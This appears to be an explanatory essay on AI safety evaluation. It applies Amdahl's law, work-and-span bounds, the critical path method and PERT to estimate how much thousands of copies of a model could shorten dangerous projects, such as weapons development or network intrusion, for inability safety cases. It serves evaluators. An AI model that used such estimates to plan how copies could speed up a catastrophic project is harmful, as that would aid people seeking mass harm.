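# Estimating the serial fraction of dangerous projects with critical-path methods

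## Why the serial fraction matters when an AI can be copied

The serial fraction of a project is the share of its work that must be done in sequence. It limits how much sooner a large team can finish than one worker. Computer engineers have used the idea since the 1960s to predict how much a program gains from extra processors. Project planners reach the same limit by mapping which tasks must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks is called the critical path, and extra staff cannot finish the project in less time than that chain takes. The idea matters for AI safety because a developer can run thousands of copies of one trained model at once.

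The simplest test of a model uses one copy. Suppose an evaluator finds that one copy would need 1,000 days to finish a dangerous project, such as building a weapon, breaking into a protected network, or doing AI research without human staff. That is too slow for a group that has to finish in 60 days, but the group may be able to run 10,000 copies. They would finish in under two and a half hours if the work divided perfectly, but would still take 1,000 days if every step had to wait for the previous one. Real projects fall between these extremes, and the serial fraction determines where.

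Developers already run thousands of copies of a model together. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can use tools and send each other messages, which reached a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI gives no time for a single agent on either problem, so the figures show how many copies can work together but not how much faster they are than one. The forum post *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that training a large model already amounts to running many copies in parallel, so whoever could pay for the training has the machines to run a huge number of copies afterwards. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year. But a group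 that steals or downloads a model has only the machines it can rent or buy, and an evaluator will rarely know how many that is.

### The inability argument

Copies of a model cause the most trouble for inability arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard steps. Testers list the strategies by which a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. For each strategy they design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the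 real thing. They train the model on the proxy tasks to bring out any hidden ability and show that it still fails, preferably on easier versions too, which gives a margin of safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to computer intrusion and lists ways each could fail.

Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities are getting weaker as models improve. Early in 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that they would fail within a year. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so the argument no longer works at that threshold. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the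 rare experts on whom new weapons depend, and it placed the model well below its own staff in AI research. The remaining inability claims are mostly about long, hard projects, which are the ones someone would want to assign to thousands of copies.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the underlying premise that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. This premise can fail for a thousand copies even if it holds for one. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a large collection of AIs that shares insights and so manages what no single one could. They concede that standard tests may become impractical for thousands of systems, and suggest measuring how research quality changes as the number of copies grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research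 Priorities* (2026) also advises companies to test how agents behave together, even when each has passed its tests alone. Both proposals are sensible, but nobody is going to run a whole weapons project at several team sizes to time it, so evaluators have to calculate how its duration depends on the number of copies.

### Amdahl's law

The engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in words in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to be inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors did the rest.

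Weigel (2017), in *Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers*, derives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name from a job with two parts. Let the whole job take one worker one unit of time. A share f of it cannot be split. The rest, 1 − f, divides evenly among any number of workers. N workers then need time f for the first part and (1 − f)/N for the second. The speedup, S, is the time one worker takes divided by the time N workers take:

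S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

As N grows, (1 − f)/N shrinks towards zero, and S rises towards 1/f but never exceeds it. If f is 0.1 in the 1,000-day project, 100 days of the work cannot be split.

| Copies | Days on the serial part | Days on the rest | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 100.09 | 9.99 |

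Going from 10 copies to 100 saves 81 days, but going from 100 to 10,000 saves less than nine. A group with 60 days fails with any number of copies, while a group with 150 days needs only 18. So when time is the only obstacle, an inability argument holds for any number of copies if the deadline is shorter than the serial part, and the evaluator does not have to guess how many machines an adversary owns.

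The ceiling limits only the speedup from copying. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. Evaluators should worry about the converse, that faster sequential work makes copying more useful. If a new model does every step twice as fast, copying still gives at most a tenfold speedup, but the serial part falls from 100 days to 50, and 45 copies can now meet the 60-day deadline.

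Amdahl's law also omits two things, with opposite effects on a safety argument. First, it ignores communication overhead. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the rule that communication overhead grows quadratically as people join a late project. This omission is harmless for a safety argument because it makes the copies look faster than they would be. Second, the law assumes that one copy would finish if it had long enough. If some step is beyond a single copy however long it works, there is no one-worker time to divide, and if many copies could manage the step by pooling what they know, as in the example from Clymer and colleagues, the ceiling on speedup gives no protection.

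### Work, span and the task network

Few projects consist of one indivisible part and one perfectly divisible part. To make a school magazine, for example, the editors first spend 2 hours agreeing on the contents. Eight articles then take 5 hours each to write and 1 hour each to edit. When all eight are ready, laying out the pages takes 6 hours, and proofreading them then takes another 4. A diagram of these tasks and the links between them is called a task network.

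The magazine's work, T1, is the total time one person would need to do everything, which is 2 + 40 + 8 + 6 + 4, or 60 hours. Its span, T∞, is the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks. That chain runs through the planning, any one article, the layout and the proofreading, and takes 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 4, or 18 hours. Even unlimited helpers could not produce the magazine faster than that. Writers on parallel computing define the serial fraction, f, in more than one way, but defining it as span divided by work lets us calculate the ceiling on speedup, 1/f, directly from the task network. For the magazine, f is 18/60, or 0.3, and the ceiling is about 3.3. This ceiling is also the average parallelism, A, which is the average number of people the project can keep busy.

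Eight people reach that ceiling. Each takes one article, and they finish the magazine in 18 hours; a ninth would have nothing to do. Yet Amdahl's formula with f = 0.3 and N = 8 gives a speedup of only 2.6, because the formula counts the 18 hours as time when only one person can work. In the network, the other seven people write their articles while the eighth works on the longest chain.

Weigel gives the bounds that do hold for a network. N workers can be at most N times as fast as one, and at most T1/T∞ times as fast. A team that never leaves a worker idle while a task is ready will finish in at most T∞ + (T1 − T∞)/N, a result known as Brent's lemma. Dividing T1 by that time gives Amdahl's formula, with f equal to span over work (T∞/T1). The formula therefore gives a speedup that such a team is sure to reach and may exceed by a factor of almost two. An evaluator who wants to rule out a given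 speedup should use the upper bound, which is the smaller of N and 1/f. For ten copies and f = 0.1 that bound is 10, while the table has 5.3. At 10,000 copies the two figures are almost the same.

### A larger job in the same time

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories reported results that seemed to break Amdahl's law. Three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% achieved speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a machine with 1,024 processors. For serial shares of that size, Amdahl's formula gives speedups between about 110 and 200.

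The explanation is that Gustafson let the job grow with the number of processors. He pointed out that people who get a bigger computer usually run a finer or longer simulation in about the same time, rather than running the old problem faster. The parallel part of the work grows, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same. Let the run on N processors take one unit of time, of which a share s is serial. A single processor would need s for the serial part and N(1 − s) for the rest, so the scaled speedup is s + N(1 − s). With s = 0.1 and 100 workers, the speedup is 90.1, and it keeps rising with N. Amdahl's law still holds. The serial part is only about 0.1% of the larger job, and Amdahl's formula with the unrounded value also gives 90.1.

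Which law an evaluator needs depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from one finished product, and the worry is that someone gets it too soon, the size of the job is fixed and the ceiling applies. Intrusions are often different because each copy can attack a separate target. If one intrusion takes one copy 30 days, 10,000 copies can attempt 10,000 intrusions in the same 30 days, whatever the serial fraction of a single intrusion. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template covers only whether a model raises an attacker's skill, and they call for a framework that also covers larger or more frequent attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that evaluators report the change in speed and scale alongside the bottleneck that the model removes.

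An AI laboratory may use extra copies to finish one study sooner, or to run fifty studies in the same month. Copies can also try many routes to a single goal, as OpenAI's groups of agents did when the company encouraged them to explore different approaches. This does little to shorten any one route, but it raises the odds that some route succeeds, and Amdahl's ceiling does not limit those odds. The evaluator therefore has to define the job before estimating f.

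### Where an estimate can come from

Once the job is fixed, an evaluator can estimate f from four sources. Some analysts have published task networks with durations for comparable projects, from which the evaluator can calculate work and span. Where no network exists, specialists can estimate the tasks, dependencies and durations. Records of past projects show how quickly large and well-funded teams finished. The fourth source is timed runs by teams of AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), for instance, compares the speedups of such teams on coding tasks with the predictions of Amdahl's law.

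None of the four sources will give f exactly, and a modest error can change whether the project could meet the 60-day deadline. At f = 0.1, the 1,000-day project cannot finish in less than 100 days. At f = 0.05, it can finish in little more than 50, and 95 copies would meet the deadline. An evaluator needs an estimate from each source and some idea of whether its error is small enough for the bound to be reliable.

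## From a task network to a serial fraction

To calculate a serial fraction, an evaluator needs the work and the span. Project planners have used the critical path method to find both since the late 1950s. It takes a list of tasks, with their durations and dependencies, and finds the critical path.

Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the method began at the end of 1956, when the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to see what he could do about scheduling. Walker took the problem to the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, where the mathematician James Kelley turned it into equations. Their first test network, for a small mixing and packaging plant, had 61 jobs. They called its longest chain the "main chain"; the name "critical path" came from the team that developed PERT, a similar system, for the US Navy. Kelley and Walker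 (1959) presented the method to a conference of computer engineers in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*.

### The forward and backward passes

Kelley and Walker separated planning from scheduling. Planners first write down what has to happen and in what order, without dates. For each job, they ask what comes immediately before it, what comes immediately after, and what can happen at the same time. They add durations only after this. Each job must finish before the next one in its chain starts. Planners can always arrange this, if necessary by splitting a job at the point where its successor could begin.

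An invented project with seven tasks illustrates the steps. Each duration is the number of weeks one worker would need. Task A (4 weeks) comes first. B (6), C (10) and D (8) can start once A is done. E (12) follows B, F (5) follows both C and D, and G (3) follows both E and F.

The forward pass finds the earliest time each task can start. A starts at time 0 and finishes at the end of week 4, so B, C and D can start then. A task with several predecessors cannot start until the last of them finishes. F has to wait for C, which finishes at week 14, although D finishes at week 12. G has to wait for E, which finishes at week 22, and the project ends at week 25.

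The backward pass starts from that end date and finds the latest time at which each task can finish without delaying the project. G must start by week 22, so E and F must finish by then. F must therefore start by week 17, which is also the latest finish for C and D. A task with several successors must finish by the earliest of their latest start times. A must finish by week 4 because B must start then, although C could start as late as week 7 and D as late as week 9.

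| Task | Weeks | Follows | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | A | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | A | 4 | 14 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| D | 8 | A | 4 | 12 | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| E | 12 | B | 10 | 22 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| F | 5 | C, D | 14 | 19 | 17 | 22 | 3 |
| G | 3 | E, F | 22 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 0 |

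A task's slack is its latest start minus its earliest start, and the tasks with no slack form the critical path, A–B–E–G. C and F each have three weeks of slack, but they share it, so if C uses all three weeks, F has none left. Kelley estimated in 1989 that drawing the network intelligently and calculating these times gives 90% of the method's value.

The span of this project is 25 weeks and the work is 48 weeks, the sum of the second column. The serial fraction is 25/48, or 0.52, and the ceiling on speedup is 48/25, or 1.92. A group could not quite halve the time that one copy of an AI would take, however many copies it ran.

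### Sharing the tasks among a few workers

Three workers are enough to finish in 25 weeks, because the project never has more than three tasks open at once. Two workers need 28 weeks. Only one of them can work during A and G, which together take 7 weeks. The other tasks add up to 41 weeks of work, which takes two people at least 21 weeks if they don't split a task between them. They can do it in 21 if one takes B, C and F and the other takes D and E.

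A poor order of tasks can delay a project even if no worker is ever idle while a task is ready. If the two workers start with C and D and leave B until later, they finish in week 33. A common rule, taught in a lecture in the University of Texas at Austin's *Parallel Computing*, is to start whichever task has the longest chain from its start to the end of the project. Here the rule gives 29 weeks, one more than the best schedule. Leiserson points out in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* that finding the best schedule for a large network is computationally intractable. An evaluator can mostly avoid this problem, because the span and the work do not depend on who does what.

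### Rival definitions

An evaluator might count only A and G as serial, because no other task can run beside them. They take 7 of the 48 weeks, which gives a serial fraction of 0.15 and a ceiling of 6.9, more than three times the ceiling from the span. The evaluator might instead count all the time when only one worker is busy, assuming every task starts as early as possible. This adds the last three weeks of E, after F has finished, and gives a serial fraction of 10/48, or 0.21, and a ceiling of 4.8.

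Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, found the same kind of gap in a program of 18 equal steps that he took from Leiserson. The program's longest chain has nine steps, so work divided by span limits the speedup to 2. Gunther counted as serial only the steps that stand alone on their row of the diagram, which gave him a ceiling of 4.5. His text counts four such steps, but his list of rows has five, which would make the ceiling 3.6, still above 2.

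No team can beat any of these ceilings, but the larger ones are far above what any team could reach. With unlimited copies, the count that includes only A and G gives a minimum duration of 7 weeks, but the chain through B and E takes 25. An evaluator who relied on that count could not rule out a group with a deadline of 20 weeks, whereas one who used span over work could. In a safety argument, the other definitions only make the argument weaker than it has to be. Putting an f from one definition into a formula meant for another can do harm, as the bounds for a team of a given size show.

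### Bounds for a team of a given size

*Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems* (Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska, 1989) uses the average parallelism, A (unrelated to the first task of the example), to bound the speedup of a team of N workers. The upper bound is the familiar one, the smaller of N and A.

Kim (2011) sketches a short proof of the lower bound in *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, a set of slides on the paper. The proof applies to teams in which nobody stands idle while a task is ready. If the team finishes in time T(N), its workers' time on the project adds up to N × T(N), all of it either busy or idle. The busy time is the work, which equals A × T∞.

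Now consider the moments when somebody is idle. Every task that is ready must be under way at such a moment, because otherwise the idle worker would have picked it up. The longest chain of unfinished tasks begins with a ready task, so that chain is getting shorter. It had length T∞ at the start, and so the moments with an idle worker cannot add up to more than T∞. At least one worker is busy at each of them, which leaves at most N − 1 idle. The idle time is therefore at most (N − 1) × T∞, and it follows that

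T(N) ≤ T∞ × (A + N − 1)/N

S = T1/T(N) ≥ NA/(N + A − 1)

Substituting A = 1/f into the last expression and multiplying the numerator and denominator by f gives N/(fN + 1 − f), which equals 1/(f + (1 − f)/N). This is Amdahl's formula, the same lower bound on speedup that Brent's lemma gives.

Amdahl's formula also gives an upper limit on the speedup if f includes only work that can't overlap with any other task. Only one worker is busy during A and G, which take 7 weeks in total. N workers need at least 41/N weeks for the other tasks, so no team can finish in less than 7 + 41/N weeks. Dividing the 48 weeks of total work by that time gives Amdahl's formula with f = 7/48. The table compares the two uses of the formula for the seven-task project, in weeks.

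| Workers | Floor on speed: done by 25 + 23/N | Best schedule | Limit from work and span | Limit from tasks A and G: 7 + 41/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 28 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 25 | 25 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 25 | 25 | 11.1 |

With two workers, the limit from A and G is tighter, at 27.5 weeks against 25 from the span. With three or more workers, the span gives the tighter limit. Both limits are valid, so an evaluator can calculate both and keep the longer time.

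*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* makes this mix-up in one set of experiments, where teams of up to five AI agents worked on 20 programming subtasks. Ten of the subtasks formed a chain and the other ten were independent. The paper sets the parallel share at 0.5 and plots Amdahl's formula as the limit on speedup, which gives 1.33 for two agents. But if the subtasks take equal time, one agent can work through the chain while the other does the independent ten, and they finish in half the time one agent would need, a speedup of 2. For five agents the formula gives 1.67, but the real ceiling is still 2. A team could therefore exceed the plotted line, and an evaluator who used that line as a bound on dangerous work would set the bound too low.

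Real teams can also fall below the floor, because the proof leaves out the time agents lose sending messages or overwriting each other's files.

Eager and colleagues also proved that speedup and efficiency cannot both be poor. Efficiency is speedup divided by N, or the share of the time that the average worker is busy. The sum of efficiency and the fraction of the ceiling that the team has reached always exceeds one, so a team that has reached only a quarter of its ceiling must be keeping its workers busy more than three quarters of the time. Adding copies still speeds up the work considerably at that stage. If the average parallelism is 9, for example, a second worker raises the speed by at least 80%.

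Speedup levels off soon after N passes the average parallelism, A. Kim notes that a team of 4A workers can gain at most about 25% more speed, however many workers are added. For a project with f = 0.1, A is 10, so 40 workers achieve a speedup of at least 8.2 out of a possible 10.

### Calendar time and work

The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from the inputs. In a real schedule, a task's duration is usually the time a crew took or expected to take. When Kelley and Walker's team of engineers planned a $10 million plant for DuPont, they based each normal duration on the crew size they would usually assign and each shortest duration on the largest reasonable crew.

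Suppose that a crew of four does task E in the invented project and one worker does each of the other tasks. E still takes 12 weeks, but if the crew shares the work evenly, it contains 48 weeks of work. Total work then rises from 48 weeks to 84, f falls from 0.52 to 0.30, and the ceiling rises from 1.92 to 3.4. If an evaluator tests a model and finds that one copy would take 84 weeks, dividing by the incorrect ceiling of 1.92 gives a shortest time of almost 44 weeks. A large team could finish in 25, so the evaluator would be telling people they had about 19 weeks more than they did.

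The span may also be shorter than the one calculated from the schedule. If 12 workers could do E in 4 weeks, the chain through B and E would shrink to 17 weeks, and the 22-week chain through C and F would become critical. The span would then be 22 weeks and the ceiling 3.8. Strictly, the span should be calculated from each task's minimum duration. Planners use the term "crashing" for shortening critical tasks by spending extra resources on them.

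Some durations contain no work. Kelley and Walker entered each delivery as a separate job because other jobs had to wait for it. If D is an eight-week wait for a delivery, a single worker can work on C in the meantime and needs only 40 weeks for the project. The span is still 25 weeks, so f is 0.63 and the ceiling drops to 1.6. Counting waits as work therefore makes copying look more useful than it is. In a safety argument that is the better mistake, although it can lead an evaluator to dismiss a sound argument.

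### Schedules that reflect a human team

The speedup ceiling of 1.92 applies to the 48 weeks that one worker would need for the seven tasks. A schedule for a human project already has people working in parallel. If two people took 28 weeks, dividing 28 by 1.92 would give under 15 weeks, which is impossible because the critical path takes 25. The largest possible speedup over the two-person team is 28/25, or 1.12.

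The opposite error is to treat the 28 weeks as the span, when three of them were needed only because the team lacked a third person. Kelley and Walker report a schedule that called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Fitting the work to the 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Someone who saw only the total time in such a project's records couldn't tell that a shortage of mechanics had caused part of it. If copies of an AI could do the mechanics' job, the shortage and the delay would disappear.

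Shortages can also add links to the network. Suppose only one specialist can do C and D, so the planner draws a link from C to D to keep them from overlapping. The chain A–C–D–F–G then takes 30 weeks, f rises to 0.63, and the ceiling falls to 1.6. Kelley and Walker advised against drawing such links. Three jobs that share a crew can be done in six orders, and a diagram that fixes one order leaves out the other five. This advice matters even more to an evaluator, because a second copy of the specialist removes the reason for the link.

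Safety and space can also limit how much work in a task network runs in parallel. One job might have to wait because doing it beside another would be unsafe, and a job that could use ten workers might have room for only five. Adding copies of an AI system does not create more room, but a group that does not care about its own safety might ignore a link that a responsible organisation would respect. So for every link and every crew limit, the evaluator has to ask why it is there and whether that reason would still hold for the people or AI systems in question.

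The same issue arises with records of an AI agent's work, since an agent working alone carries out its steps one after another whether or not they depend on each other. Weigel calls the equivalent habit in programming implicit serialism. Programmers write independent steps as a list, and anyone who reads the list as a chain of dependencies will overstate the span. He thinks that removing these needless dependencies and shortening the span in other ways are probably the most important steps towards an efficient parallel program.

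A record that shows which step used the output of which other step is much more useful. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links the steps in an agent team's run this way, and defines the critical path as the chain with the longest total execution time. Every step adds to the cost, but steps off that path do not affect the finishing time. An evaluator can add up all the execution times to get the work, and those along the longest chain to get the span. However, these links come from one run, and another way of doing the task might have needed fewer.

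### How finely to divide the project

How finely a project is divided into tasks matters as much as the tasks' durations. Kelley and Walker observed that a job may be no more than typing a report, or may include all the development work that led up to it. Sometimes software limits determine the division. They merged the 2,200 to 2,500 jobs in a construction plan into 1,600 because their computer programs could not handle more.

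Merging tasks can raise the serial fraction a good deal, and splitting them can lower it. Suppose a planner enters B and C as a single 16-week task. E then has to wait for both, although it needs only B, and the longest chain grows to 4 + 16 + 12 + 3 = 35 weeks. The total work is still 48 weeks, so f is 0.73 and the ceiling is 1.37. Now suppose B and C stay separate, but E turns out to consist of four independent 3-week parts. The chain through E shrinks to 16 weeks and the 22-week chain through C and F becomes critical, so f is 0.46 and the ceiling is 2.2. E takes 9 weeks less, but the project is only 3 weeks shorter because C and F had only 3 weeks of slack.

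| Version of the network | Span (weeks) | f | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C merged | 35 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| The seven tasks | 25 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| E split into four parts | 22 | 0.46 | 2.18 |

Dividing a task into parts whose durations add up to the original cannot lengthen any chain in the project, because the longest chain among the parts cannot exceed the original duration, however the parts are linked. The span can only fall or stay the same, so a coarse network gives an f that is correct or too high, and a ceiling on speedup that is correct or too low. If the whole project is entered as one task, f is 1 and copying appears useless. Overestimating f is dangerous for an inability argument because it makes the project look harder to speed up than it is, and a published network with a few dozen broad tasks can easily lead to this error.

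The rule assumes that the coarse list includes every task, but coarse lists often omit some. On the $10 million plant, DuPont's regular schedulers had listed the deliveries they thought critical. Kelley and Walker's team entered all 156 deliveries and restraints from the design work. Only seven deliveries proved critical, and three of those were missing from the schedulers' list. Omitting a task on the critical path makes the span too short, so an evaluator cannot tell from the number of tasks alone whether a coarse network makes the span too long or too short. Uncertain durations can also move the critical path from one chain to another.

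Evidence from AI agents suggests that finer networks contain a lot of hidden parallelism, but that there is a limit to how much of it a team can use. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, took an existing system in which several agents cooperate on questions that involve web searches, files and code, and reorganised it to run independent steps at the same time. This shortened the average critical path by 35% on the easiest questions and 51% on the hardest. An evaluator who had measured the span from the original runs would have overestimated it by about a factor of two on the hardest questions.

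Xu and colleagues then tried cutting the tasks more finely. On questions of medium difficulty, with five independent attempts at each question, the finer version took 174 seconds, compared with 188 for the moderate version and 207 when the steps within each attempt ran in strict order. But its accuracy was only 25%, compared with 37% for the moderate version and 33% for the strict order. They attribute the loss to redundant steps and trouble putting the pieces back together. These are short question-answering tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to a project of many months, but the difficulty of putting the pieces back together probably does. Weigel's rule for programs is to use the smallest tasks that still justify the overhead of scheduling them.

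Fine division also breaks the assumption that the amount of work stays the same. The finer version in that experiment processed 124,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), about 40% more than the 88,000 of the strict order. An evaluator who counts the extra work in T1 will overestimate the ceiling. In the invented project, suppose that combining the four parts of E takes another 2 weeks. The span stays at 22 weeks, because the chain through E is now only 18 weeks long. The total work rises to 50 weeks, which gives a ceiling of 50/22, or 2.27. But a single worker would not split E and would still need 48 weeks, so a team can be at most 48/22, or 2.18, times as fast as that worker. Weigel recommends the same baseline for programs, the best serial version, even if it uses a different method from the parallel one.

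## Uncertain task durations

The seven-task project has a span of exactly 25 weeks because each task has one fixed duration. Nobody knows the task durations of a real research project that precisely, so its span, serial fraction and earliest possible finish date are uncertain too. Overestimating how long the project takes makes a safety claim too strong, while underestimating it makes the claim too cautious.

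### Three estimates for each task

The US Navy faced this problem in the late 1950s while developing the Polaris missile, which depended on research that nobody had done before. It created PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues described in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959). According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958), engineers had told the PERT team that the only realistic way to estimate the duration of a research task was to give a range.

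The team therefore asked for three numbers per task, from the people who would do or supervise the work. The optimistic time, a, is one that the task has practically no hope of beating. The likely time, m, is the most probable one. The pessimistic time, b, is one that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would need, leaving aside disasters that no reasonable plan would allow for. PERT turns these into an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far a duration typically falls from its average:

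mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

The second formula uses a rule of thumb that the standard deviation of a distribution with one peak is about a sixth of its range. For the first, the team assumed that durations follow a beta distribution, a curve with fixed ends whose peak can sit anywhere between them. Finding its exact mean requires solving a cubic equation, so they used a linear approximation, which is good unless the likely time is close to one end. If the likely time equals the optimistic time, the formula underestimates the mean by about 4% of the range. The team said that the choice of the beta curve was "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". Clark (1962) was still answering analysts' questions about where the assumption came from in *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*.

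The seven tasks can have three estimates each and keep the same average durations.

| Task | Optimistic | Likely | Pessimistic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 1.67 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 2.33 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| E | 6 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 2.67 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1.67 |
| G | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

The critical path based on the mean durations is again A–B–E–G, and PERT adds the means along it to get 25 weeks. It then adds the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) to get 10.8, so the finish date has a standard deviation of 3.3 weeks. If the total follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the group has an 18% chance of finishing within 22 weeks.

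Reporting 25 weeks as the shortest possible time would be too strong a claim, because 25 weeks is an average and, under PERT, the group has about an even chance of finishing sooner. The reported minimum should be a time that the group is very unlikely to beat.

That date depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. PERT assumes that task durations are independent and that one path is so much longer than the rest that no other path could become critical. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, 1964) examines errors from the beta curve, the two formulas and imprecise estimates, and then errors in the network as a whole. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) reports MacCrimmon and Ryavec's extreme cases as errors of 33% in the expected time and 17% in the standard deviation, with errors below 5 or 10% in more realistic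 cases. Errors in a single task's mean can go in either direction, so they can make a safety claim too strong or too cautious.

### Merge bias

An estimate based on only one path always understates the project's expected duration. When two paths meet, the next task has to wait for the slower one, and on average the slower of two uncertain paths takes longer than either does alone. This underestimate is called merge bias.

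Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives a short proof. Call the path lengths Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and let Y₁ be the path with the longest expected length. Whatever durations turn up, the longest path is at least as long as Y₁, because Y₁ is one of the candidates. Averaging over all the possible outcomes gives

E[max(Y₁, Y₂, …)] ≥ E[Y₁] = max(E[Y₁], E[Y₂], …)

The left side is the expected span and the right side is PERT's figure. They are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest.

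Suppose the durations of two independent paths are normally distributed, each with a mean of 25 weeks and a standard deviation of 5. The longer duration equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has a mean of 25 weeks. The difference between the durations has a standard deviation of 5√2, or 7.07 weeks, so the mean gap is 7.07 × √(2/π), or 5.64 weeks. Half of that is 2.8, so both paths are finished after 27.8 weeks on average, compared with the PERT estimate of 25.

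The Navy's team knew that PERT could underestimate a project's duration when parallel paths meet. They calculated that two parallel one-year tasks, each with a standard deviation of a month, would take about twelve and a half months, and guessed that their schedule might be a couple of months too short. They kept the simple method because a computer could run it quickly and it still showed which delays mattered. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for the mean and variance of the longer of two normal durations, which planners can apply repeatedly when more than two paths meet. Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, gave a way to calculate a lower bound on the expected duration that is never worse than PERT's figure and usually much better. In a later report, which Möhring quotes, Fulkerson said the PERT model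 seemed useful but complained of "hard-sell advertising and exaggerated claims".

For the seven tasks, Clark's formulas give an expected finish of 25.7 weeks and about a 9% chance of finishing within 22 weeks, half of PERT's estimate. Dividing 25.7 by the 48 weeks of total work gives a serial fraction of 0.53 and a speedup ceiling of 1.87, compared with 0.52 and 1.92 before. Ignoring merge bias makes a project look faster and more divisible than it is, which makes a safety claim too cautious.

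The correction is small in this example, but it grows with the number of paths of similar length. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, simulated parallel paths that each had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected finish was 10.55 with two paths, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten. A second path with a mean of 8 raised the expected finish only to 10.04. The correction also shrinks when paths share tasks, because the shared part cannot make one path longer than the other. Two chains with a mean of 50 finished after 51.24 on average when separate and 50.80 when they shared three of their five tasks.

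Estimates of the size of merge bias vary widely. In *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, Roos and den Hertog (2021) calculated the longest expected project duration that any distributions with the given task averages and ranges could produce. On a standard library of test projects, it exceeded PERT's figure by less than 1% on average and always by less than 3%, but they let task durations deviate by only up to 15%. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) report field data in which the standard deviation was 37% of the mean for the least variable set of tasks and about 100% for the median set. Sullivan and Hayya cite a constructed example from Hartley and Wortham in which PERT's figure was too low by 172%. Dangerous projects that depend on new research probably have task durations closer to the variable end of this range, where merge bias can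 be large.

### Simulating the schedule

The exact probability of finishing by a given date is hard to compute for large networks. Möhring cites a proof that this problem belongs to a class for which efficient methods are very unlikely to exist. Van Slyke's alternative was Monte Carlo simulation, which plays the project out many times on a computer. The method needs little change to produce a serial fraction.

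1. Give every task a distribution of durations, which may come from experts' three estimates or from records.
2. Draw one duration for each task at random from its distribution.
3. Run the forward pass on those durations to find the span, and note which tasks are on the critical path.
4. Add up the durations of all the tasks that involve work to get T1, and divide the span by it to get f.
5. Repeat from the second step, usually thousands of times, and keep every result.

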